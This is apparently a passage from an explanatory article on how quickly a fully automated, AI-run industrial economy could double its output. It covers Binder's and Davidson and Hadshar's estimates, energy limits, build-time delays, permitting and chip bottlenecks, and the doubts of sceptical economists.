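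Surprisingly, Germany and Japan, which are known for their machinery, rank below France and the US. Part of the difference may come from how each country's statisticians value old buildings and equipment. China, which has the largest manufacturing sector, is the most important country missing from the comparison. In reply to a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder said he couldn't find reliable data for China but expected it to be somewhat faster, because its industry uses more labour and less capital.

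Fossil fuels also limit how long these rates could last. Binder estimates that about half of all recoverable oil is gone and that 1,500 billion barrels remain. Doubling the world's buildings, machines and infrastructure would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and expanding them to five times their current size would take more than remains. One reader pointed out that companies can make oil from coal or gas, though they would have to do so on a far larger scale than they do now.

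Binder therefore also calculated growth rates for an economy that replaces all its fossil fuel with electricity from a single source. He assumed that electric machines need a third as much energy as the fuel they replace. The rates below are for plants running around the clock. With today's energy supply, the rate for such plants is 0.79. The costs for 2030 and 2035 are forecasts.

| Source of all electricity | 2023 costs | 2030 costs | 2035 costs |
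|---|---|---|---|
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

At 2023 costs, an all-nuclear economy would double in 1.4 years and one running on solar panels and batteries in 1.9. Solar without storage isn't realistic for factories that run all night. Binder agreed with a reader that four hours of batteries would not be enough for a reliable supply either, so an economy that relied only on solar power would probably grow more slowly than in the table. The nuclear economy doubles faster here partly because these figures leave out the time it takes to build reactors.

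### Could different production methods speed this up?

American factories use methods that suit expensive workers and low interest rates. Binder later estimated that an automated economy could grow faster by switching to other existing methods, doubling every four to eight months (a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year). Unlike the earlier figures, this range includes build times, but he shortens them to match the fastest builds on record and allows no time for permits or suppliers' queues.

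He considered five changes.

- Companies could stop paying for things that only human workers need, such as offices, personnel departments and drivers' cabs.
- AI could manage the average plant more like the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant better than 90% of the others gets about 50% more output from the same inputs as the average plant. Binder assumes AI could close about a third of the gap.
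- Builders could use cheaper equipment and buildings that wear out sooner.
- Factories could use more labour and fewer machines, because robots would do the work for about 8% of today's wages.
- Industries could return to older methods that needed less capital. With free labour, the US economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as today's, because its factories used more workers and fewer machines for each dollar of output.

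Faster economic growth strengthens the case for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment. Suppose a $100 machine loses a tenth of its value each year, and an $80 machine that does the same work loses a fifth. If investors want a 5% return, the durable machine costs $15 a year ($5 for the return and $10 for wear) and the cheaper one costs $20. If they want 60%, because they could earn that much elsewhere in a fast-growing economy, the durable machine costs $70 a year and the cheaper one $64.

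Binder's results, with plants running around the clock, are as follows.

| Methods | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 2017 methods, nothing for human workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
| The same, with better management, cheaper equipment and more labour | 1.28 | 6.5 months |
| The same, with the largest savings on equipment he thinks possible | 1.41 | 6 months |
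| Older methods for the goods easiest to compare, nothing for human workers | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Older methods for all comparable goods, nothing for human workers, better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69 to 1.84 | 4.5 to 5 months |

The limits on how much cheaper equipment could get are among the weakest inputs. Binder asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to list the main parts of each kind of building and machine, judge which parts had room for savings and choose a limit. He says no measurements support these limits, though he trusts the total more than any single one, because most buildings and machines have a core whose function leaves little room for savings. Including the savings raises the growth rate from 1.28 to 1.41, so his range wouldn't change much without them.

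The two other changes in the third row matter more. Economists have measured how companies replace machines with labour when wages change a little, and Binder applies their findings to a fall in wages of more than 90%. Nobody knows how much of the gap between average and excellent plants comes from getting more out of machines, which speeds up growth, and how much comes from saving labour, which hardly matters once labour is cheap. Binder assumes that each accounts for half of the gap.

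The highest rates depend on methods from as far back as 1947. Binder could match only 97 of the 398 industries with older versions, and he compares some goods by their inflation-adjusted prices, which are weak evidence of whether a 1963 product would do a modern one's job. He is most confident about removing what companies spend on human workers, but that change alone raises the rate only to 0.88. A rate of 1 or more requires at least one of the less certain changes to work.

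### How Davidson and Hadshar reach about a year

Davidson and Hadshar make two rough estimates of how fast robots could multiply at first. The first compares what factories produce in a year with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (their note prints billions by mistake). At that pace, factories would take about two years to produce as much value as they cost. Davidson and Hadshar expect running day and night to more than make up for the cost of replacing workers, and better AI management to make production two to four times as fast. This would bring the first doubling down to a year or less.

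Unlike Binder's method, this shortcut leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that factories depend on. It also ignores the growth that new factories add during the two years, which would shorten the doubling time to about 1.4 years, and wear, which would lengthen it.

They also estimate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. Binder's cheaper robot would pay for itself in six weeks.

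But a robot can pay for itself long before the economy can copy it. Its work is valuable at first because workers are scarce, and that value would fall as robots multiplied. Robot makers would also run out of existing factories and have to build new ones quickly, which costs more. Davidson and Hadshar allow for the factories, which raises their estimate to one or two years. They then lower it to a year or less because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. They put less weight on this method.

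The two groups' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they did not work entirely independently. Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt suggested that Davidson and Hadshar compare factories' output with their cost, and Davidson commented on a draft of Binder's post.

### Why growth might accelerate

Binder's main estimate assumes constant technology, so its growth rate stays constant. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to become cheaper as companies make more of them, and if a robot takes half as many resources to make, the number of robots grows twice as fast. In the research they cite, costs halve after production doubles about three times for the economy as a whole, one to ten times for chemicals and two to ten times for energy. Computer chips needed only a fifth of a doubling, but Davidson and Hadshar call them an outlier. They expect robots to need one to five doublings.

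Suppose an industry's first doubling takes a year and its growth rate then doubles after every three doublings. Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase, would take about five and a half years, compared with ten years at a constant growth rate. The same increase would take seven and a half years if the growth rate doubled after every five doublings, and about two years if it doubled after each one.

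Davidson and Hadshar warn that growth would be slower if some other kind of capital, such as factories or infrastructure, got cheaper more slowly than robots. This seems likely for some kinds of capital. US nuclear plants became more expensive as builders repeated the same designs, and the world has already made so much steel and concrete that doubling cumulative output would take far longer than doubling the number of humanoid robots.

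One estimate of the upper limit on speed is based on living things. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so days or weeks might be the fastest that machines could ever copy themselves. Energy would eventually limit the number of robots. If each used as much power as a human body, 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 100 trillion of them.

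### Earlier estimates

Binder lists several other estimates that a fully automated industry could double in roughly a year, including one by the economist Robin Hanson from 2001 and one by Epoch AI from 2025. Hanson made his two decades before modern AI, so the idea doesn't depend on recent excitement about chatbots. Binder also says that Carl Shulman, who discussed the subject in 2023, expects far faster growth than most economists do. These estimates all assume that machines can replace human labour, so their agreement is little evidence about whether that will happen.

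### What if some tasks resist automation?

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments over whether AI could make the economy grow ten or more times as fast as it does now. One reason for doubt, according to Epoch AI's summary of the review, *Explosive Growth from AI*, is that AI may not be able to automate enough tasks.

Binder replies that industry could still grow rapidly before the few remaining human tasks limited it. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers could move to it from the automated tasks, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. The partial speed-up formula gives the same result with p at 0.95 and the automated work taking no time. At one doubling a year, industry would reach that limit in a little over four years, and Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

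His reply works best if most people can learn the remaining tasks quickly. Winding large transformers or inspecting reactor welds takes years of training, and only a small part of the workforce does these jobs now. If AI couldn't do them, the limit would come well before a twentyfold increase, at least for transformers and reactors.

### Why do most economists expect less?

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder argues that this amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen, and cites a forecast by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who put AI's contribution at about 1% of US GDP over a decade. Binder says this forecast essentially assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. An economist could accept Binder's calculation and still forecast slow growth because they doubt its starting assumption of full automation.

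The historical record supports the economists' view. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, the more sceptical speaker points out that earlier transformative technologies did not lead to explosive growth. But he gives faster growth some chance, because some Asian economies grew by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer countries. Earlier technologies also needed people to operate them, so they are an imperfect guide to machines that don't.

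Growth theory gives another reason for doubt. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* explains that in standard models, income per person in the most advanced countries stops rising without new technology. Research can supply the technology, but new ideas may be getting harder to find. Binder replies that the models assume nobody can manufacture workers. An economy that can manufacture workers will grow by making more of them, even without new ideas.

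Vasco Grilo, who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder, thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is.

### Who would save, and who would buy?

The von Neumann rate assumes that people consume nothing. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months. He also uses a standard economic formula for how much people would choose to save:

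growth rate = (r − ρ) / θ

Here r is the von Neumann growth rate, ρ measures how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and θ measures how quickly extra spending loses value to people as they get richer. Most estimates of θ lie between 1 and 2. If r is 0.79, θ is 2 and ρ is zero, the economy grows at a rate of about 0.4 a year and doubles in 1.75 years. If people also thought there was a 10% chance each year of a war or disaster that destroyed their investments, ρ would be about 0.1 and the doubling time would rise to two years.

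Competition could push governments and companies to save more than their citizens or shareholders would like. In Binder's example, two countries start out equal. One reinvests all its output and grows at a rate of 0.8 a year, while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first has about twice the other's output.

Demand is a separate problem, because somebody has to want the output. A commenter on Binder's post asked who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that an automated industry needs no customers if its owners want more factories, for example to win an arms race or remake the world to fit an ideology. The first commenter answered that these were particular scenarios, not normal economic growth.

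Ordinary demand could absorb a lot of growth. Binder estimates that physical output would have to double more than three times to give everyone a wealthy American's living standard. But the people who need those goods would also need money to buy them, and full automation might take away their wages.

### How good are the data?

Binder probably underestimates growth because he uses American production methods from 2017, and a robot economy could drop the parts of those methods that exist only for people. However, his assumption that the US makes everything itself may raise his estimate. The US imports many of the parts in its machines and electronics, and its production tables contain little information about how much equipment it would take to make the things that American factories no longer make.

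Binder also has capital figures for only about 70 broad groups of industries, and he gives each detailed industry the average for its group. A chip fab therefore gets the same amount of equipment per dollar of output as an electronics assembly plant, although the fab needs far more. Chips make up a small share of total output, so the effect on the overall growth rate is probably small, but the method could miss a chip shortage. Binder says that a chip bottleneck might similarly be hidden inside a larger sector in his model of how the economy would move to rapid growth.

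None of the main estimates has been peer reviewed. Binder published his as online posts and says an AI model helped heavily with the appendices, which are less polished than the main text. In May 2026 he revised his assumptions about robots and computing, which moderately lowered the growth rates. But the basic method is easy to check because the US data are public and the mathematics is decades old.

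### What do current data show?

There is little sign so far that the economy is starting to grow this way. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators that should rise if AI begins to transform growth. In July 2026 it reported no decisive evidence of a transformation, rating six indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence.

Growth in output, productivity and energy use was in line with the past, while interest rates and growth in electricity generation were somewhat high. The two strong signals were the share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, and the share of business capital made up of software and research. Both shares have been rising for a long time. The lab compares recent figures with the level of each trend in 2010, so an old trend that continues can count as strong evidence.

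The lab's most relevant indicator for an industrial explosion is the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, counted across the product's whole supply chain. This share would reach 100% if machines could make the product and everything that goes into it without any people. In electronics manufacturing, the share is flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any industry is lower than it was earlier this century.

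The world's stock of robots is also growing much more slowly than a fully automated industry is estimated to grow. According to Davidson and Hadshar, the stock most recently took six years to double.

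## How much would long build times slow that doubling?

If every new plant took two years to start producing, an automated industry that could otherwise double in 0.9 years would take about 1.9 years. With a ten-year delay, it would take 4.3 years. These figures come from a simple equation that treats all capital alike. Binder's more detailed models give a doubling time of about 1.2 years during steady growth and about four years for the first doubling of energy output, but these models assume short build times.

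### Growth with a delay

Suppose an economy has one kind of capital. Each unit of it produces *a* new units a year, and the economy reinvests them all. A new unit starts work only L years after the economy commits resources to it, so the capital that starts work today is what the economy produced L years ago:

growth in K at time t = a × K(t − L)

If capital grows steadily at rate g, the stock L years ago was e^(−gL) times today's. Dividing both sides by today's stock gives

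g = a × e^(−gL)

Since g appears on both sides, we have to find it by trial. If a is 0.79 a year, the no-delay rate for plants running around the clock, and L is two years, then g is 0.37 a year.

| Delay | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in steady growth | First doubling if no projects are under way | Unfinished capital per unit working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 0.9 years | 0 |
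| 6 months | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 1.6 years | 0.3 |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 0.6 |
| 2 years | 0.37 | 1.9 years | 3.3 years | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 2.9 years | 6.3 years | 2.3 |
| 10 years | 0.16 | 4.3 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 |

With a ten-year delay, the economy doubles more than twice before a project started today is finished. This is possible because builders start a larger batch of projects each year. At any moment, the economy has 3.9 units of capital under construction for each unit in use.

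In the ten-year case, an economy that starts with no projects under way opens nothing new for ten years, however much it invests. It then takes another 1.3 years to double, because each year's completions equal 79% of the original stock.

African mining shows the same lag between starting projects and producing minerals. The continent has 658 critical-minerals projects, 36% more than in early 2025, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Africa critical-minerals pipeline surges as output lags*. Exploration projects rose 82% and development projects 70%, but producing projects rose only 11%.

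A long delay also reduces the benefit of more productive factories. With no delay, doubling *a* halves the doubling time. With a ten-year delay, doubling *a* cuts it only from 4.3 years to 3.4. Halving the delay instead would cut it to 2.9 years, so when build times are long, speeding up construction helps more than raising factory productivity.

### Binder's correction for build times

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same idea to US industry, with one delay for structures and another for everything else, mainly equipment. A delay raises the effective cost of capital because the economy could have used the same resources to grow in the meantime. Ordinary prices already include some of this cost. At a 5% interest rate, a two-year wait adds about 10% to the cost of a building. In an economy growing at a rate of 0.49 a year, the same wait makes the building cost about 2.7 times as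 much.

The table gives the resulting growth rates, with plants running around the clock and the cost of robots and computing included.

| Equipment delay | No structure delay | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 5 weeks | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

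Even the slowest combination doubles in 1.5 years. The longest structure delay is two years, which corresponds to about four years of construction because Binder counts the effective delay as half the construction time. Builders spend money throughout a project. In a one-year build, the first materials sit unused for a year and the last for almost no time, so the average delay is about six months.

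The rule works well for short builds with even spending. It overstates the delay for a fab, where the expensive tools arrive late, and understates it for a project that needs most of its money early. It is also less accurate for long builds in a fast-growing economy, because the cost of waiting compounds.

In Binder's summary figure, doubling the capital needed for mining and fossil fuels, to allow for poorer ores and a switch to renewable power, lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70 per year. Adding delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment lowers it to 0.59, a doubling time of 1.2 years. If plants ran every hour of the week, the rate would be 0.95 and the doubling time nine months. If people consume part of the output, these doubling times lengthen to 2.2 and 1.2 years.

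The six-month structure delay implies a one-year build, which is longer than the three to six months Binder thinks robot crews could achieve. His growth rate of 0.59 therefore doesn't depend on Tesla's Shanghai record. If robot crews needed nine months instead of six to build a factory, the growth rate would fall by only about 0.02.

### How long the first doubling would take

Those growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Binder estimates that, starting from today's US economy, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

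Binder divides the economy into 71 sectors and imagines a planner who decides each year how much of each sector's capacity to use and what to build. The planner can't let people's consumption fall below today's level. The planner first expands the industries that make machinery and metals, because building everything else requires their output. Binder measures the economy's size by the output of the utilities sector, since every industry needs energy and utilities grow the slowest of the most important sectors.

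| Delay on all new capital | Energy doubles, maximum reinvestment | Energy quadruples, maximum reinvestment | Energy doubles, at most half of output reinvested | Energy quadruples, at most half of output reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 6 months | 4.1 years | 6.0 years | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 1 year | 5.6 years | 7.8 years | 5.8 years | 8.4 years |

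Reinvesting more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up growth, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. If plants ran only as much as they do now, the first doubling would take 4.3 years even with no delay.

A one-year delay adds about three years to the first doubling of energy output, probably because the delays come one after another. The economy has to build machine-tool factories before it can make enough machines to equip the plants that supply power stations, and each step adds its own delay.

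Binder's four-year estimate assumes an average delay of about four to six months, which he thinks is realistic. He counts the delay as half the build time, so this implies builds of eight months to a year. EIA allows two years for a solar farm, which means a one-year delay. If everything else were as slow, the first doubling would take about 5.6 years. Factories and machines should be quicker to build than solar farms, so five years seems a reasonable reading of his model for an economy that relies on solar power.

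The halving rule also works less well for the first doubling than for steady growth. Unlike a solar farm, a factory or reactor usually produces nothing until it is nearly complete, so the first of these plants start too early in a model that halves construction time.

The model makes two other simplifications. It starts with no projects under construction, which overstates the delay, since builders had 758 GW of wind and large solar projects under way in 2025. It also assumes that investors redirect their money immediately, which understates the delay. An analyst at the mining conference reported in Canadian Mining Journal's *Mining Forum* said that investors generally look three to five years ahead. The 16 large miners that the consultancy McKinsey tracks were worth about 5.4 times as much in early 2026 as in 2015, but their production had grown by only about 5%.

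Binder expects the first robot builders to be slower than experienced ones, but he also thinks industry may begin shifting towards automation before AGI arrives, which would shorten the transition.

### Permits, queues and record speeds

In later work, Binder gave each industry its own delays and got a growth rate of 0.68, slightly above the 0.63 from his two-delay method. This version leaves out permits and order backlogs, and it assumes builders work at the fastest demonstrated speeds.

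Binder's calculation allows no time for regulation, although he writes that regulation "will undoubtedly slow deployment". S&P Global names permitting problems as the main cause of delay for mines due to start in 2026 or later, so the assumption is badly wrong for the first doubling of metal supply. It distorts the steady growth rate less. A company waiting for its first permit has usually spent little on equipment, so the wait ties up few resources, and the company can apply early for permits for later plants.

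Applying for permits early is workable for fabs and solar farms, since a developer can prepare many sites at once, but it would be hard for mines. If permitting and financing took ten years in an economy growing at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year, owners would need to start that process today for about 365 times as much mining capacity as they would if it took no time. The industry doesn't have enough known deposits for that, and opponents would block some of them.

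Permits slow growth more when they interrupt construction, because a company waiting with a half-built fab has already spent billions of dollars. TSMC's experience in Arizona, where each step needed approval, suggests that permits do interrupt construction in the US.

Binder uses the three months it takes to make a large transformer rather than the thirty months a customer waits for one, reasoning that the rest of the wait is time spent in a queue. That is reasonable for steady growth but too optimistic for the first doubling, because a gas turbine ordered today might arrive only after energy output had doubled in his model. The first doubling would have to rely on solar panels, batteries and existing gas plants, which also need transformers.

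Chips could be another bottleneck. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that advanced AI might raise the growth rate of chip manufacturing by only 20–30% in the first two to three years. It cites lead times of 12 to 18 months for the most advanced lithography machines and the need to run real wafers to find out why chips fail. Lead times alone can't explain such slow growth, because an 18-month delay in the one-delay equation still gives a doubling time of 1.6 years. The post's stronger argument is that ASML and its suppliers would struggle to expand, which Binder's model could miss. Replying to a commenter as djbinder, Binder said he was sceptical of a chip bottleneck but hadn't investigated it in detail.

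Binder assumes that AI cuts the time needed to bring complex plants into operation by about two-thirds, and does the same for the time a wafer spends in a fab, from 90 days to 30. The times Rapidus promises make 30 days conceivable, but nobody has achieved that in mass production. He is more cautious about concrete, and keeps today's two weeks for precast parts to cure even though Meta's software has already found mixes that harden faster.

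Ordinary projects are much slower than record-setting ones. McKinsey studied 58 mining projects from 2003 to 2023 and found that only 45% finished on time. On average, the projects finished 1.2 years late, which is about half the average construction time of a mine, and cost 37% more than planned.

Decades of technical progress haven't made builders faster either. Potter (2025) reviews studies showing that US construction productivity rose until the 1960s and then began to fall. One found that output per hour in construction declined slightly between 1964 and 2012, while it grew by a factor of 2.5 in the rest of the economy. This is a reason to doubt that better software will bring every project up to the record. It is weaker evidence about robot crews, because low output per worker matters little when workers are cheap and many can work at once.

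### The equation with measured build times

The table below applies the one-delay equation to build times for mines, fabs and power plants. Each row assumes all the economy's capital takes as long to build as that project, so the results show how sensitive growth is to build times and are not forecasts. The third column assumes builders commit all the money at the start, and the fourth uses Binder's halving rule.

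| Project | Build time | Doubling time, all money committed at the start | Doubling time, even spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Today's practice** | | | |
| Average mine, from discovery | 15.7 years | 5.8 years | – |
| Average mine, construction only | 2.3 years | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |
| US fab, construction to production | 2.5 years | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |
| Solar farm | 2 years | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |
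| Reactor, recent world average | 10.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.0 years |
| **Best practice** | | | |
| Fastest mine in S&P's sample, from discovery | 6 years | 3.2 years | – |
| Taiwanese fab, 2010s average | 1.8 years | 1.8 years | 1.4 years |
| Fastest large reactor | 39 months | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |
| **Physical steps only** | | | |
| Deep mine | 19 months | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |
| Fab | 5 months | 1.1 years | 1.0 years |
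| Reactor | 7 months | 1.2 years | 1.1 years |

The last three build times are rough. The mine figure is the time to sink a 1,700-metre shaft at three metres a day, and an open pit needs no shaft. The fab figure allows 28 days for concrete to harden and 120 days for the first wafers to pass through the line. The reactor figure assumes, for illustration, that crews pour the walls in 30 layers, one a week. Real projects also have to fit pipes, cables and tools around each other, so a fab would probably take longer than five months.

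With ordinary construction times for mines, fabs and solar farms, each doubling would take 1.4 to 2.0 years, not far above Binder's 1.2. Building every fab at Taiwanese rather than US speed would shorten each doubling by only one to three months. Reactors are the exception, and even at record pace they would slow growth more than solar farms built at today's pace.

For mines, the result depends mostly on whether the steps before construction are already done. If owners had completed them at enough deposits, growth could follow the 2.3-year row. If they had to start with discovery, even mines that matched the fastest on record would take six years to open, and by then the economy in Binder's model would have doubled its energy output.

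### Why one delay can't stand for all capital

Using a single average delay overstates growth if the economy needs some slow-to-build plants. Suppose 90% of capital has a one-year delay and the other 10% has a ten-year delay, and the economy needs both in fixed proportions. The average delay is 1.9 years, and using it in the equation gives a doubling time of 1.8 years. Counting the two kinds separately gives 2.5 years. If all the capital took one year, the doubling time would be 1.4 years. The slow 10% has such a large effect because the effect of waiting compounds. Binder's tables avoid some of this error by separating structures from equipment, but they use the same delay for a car factory and a reactor.

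The economy could avoid much of the slowdown by choosing plants that are quicker to build. At a growth rate of 0.5 a year, a five-year build with even spending multiplies a reactor's effective capital cost by about 3.5, while a two-year build multiplies a solar farm's by only 1.6. Owners would therefore choose solar in many places where a reactor is cheaper today. Expanding existing mines could also supply metal sooner than opening new ones. The African database lists 44 mine expansions, half of them already under way.

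The equation also leaves out wear. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year and replacements took as long to arrive as new plants, the doubling time would rise from 4.3 to 5.2 years with a ten-year delay, but only from 1.9 to 2.0 years with a two-year delay. The equation also holds technology constant, whereas Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to improve as production grows. Still, they expect industry to speed up later and more slowly than AI research, partly because building robots with robots involves a longer time lag than using AI to improve AI.
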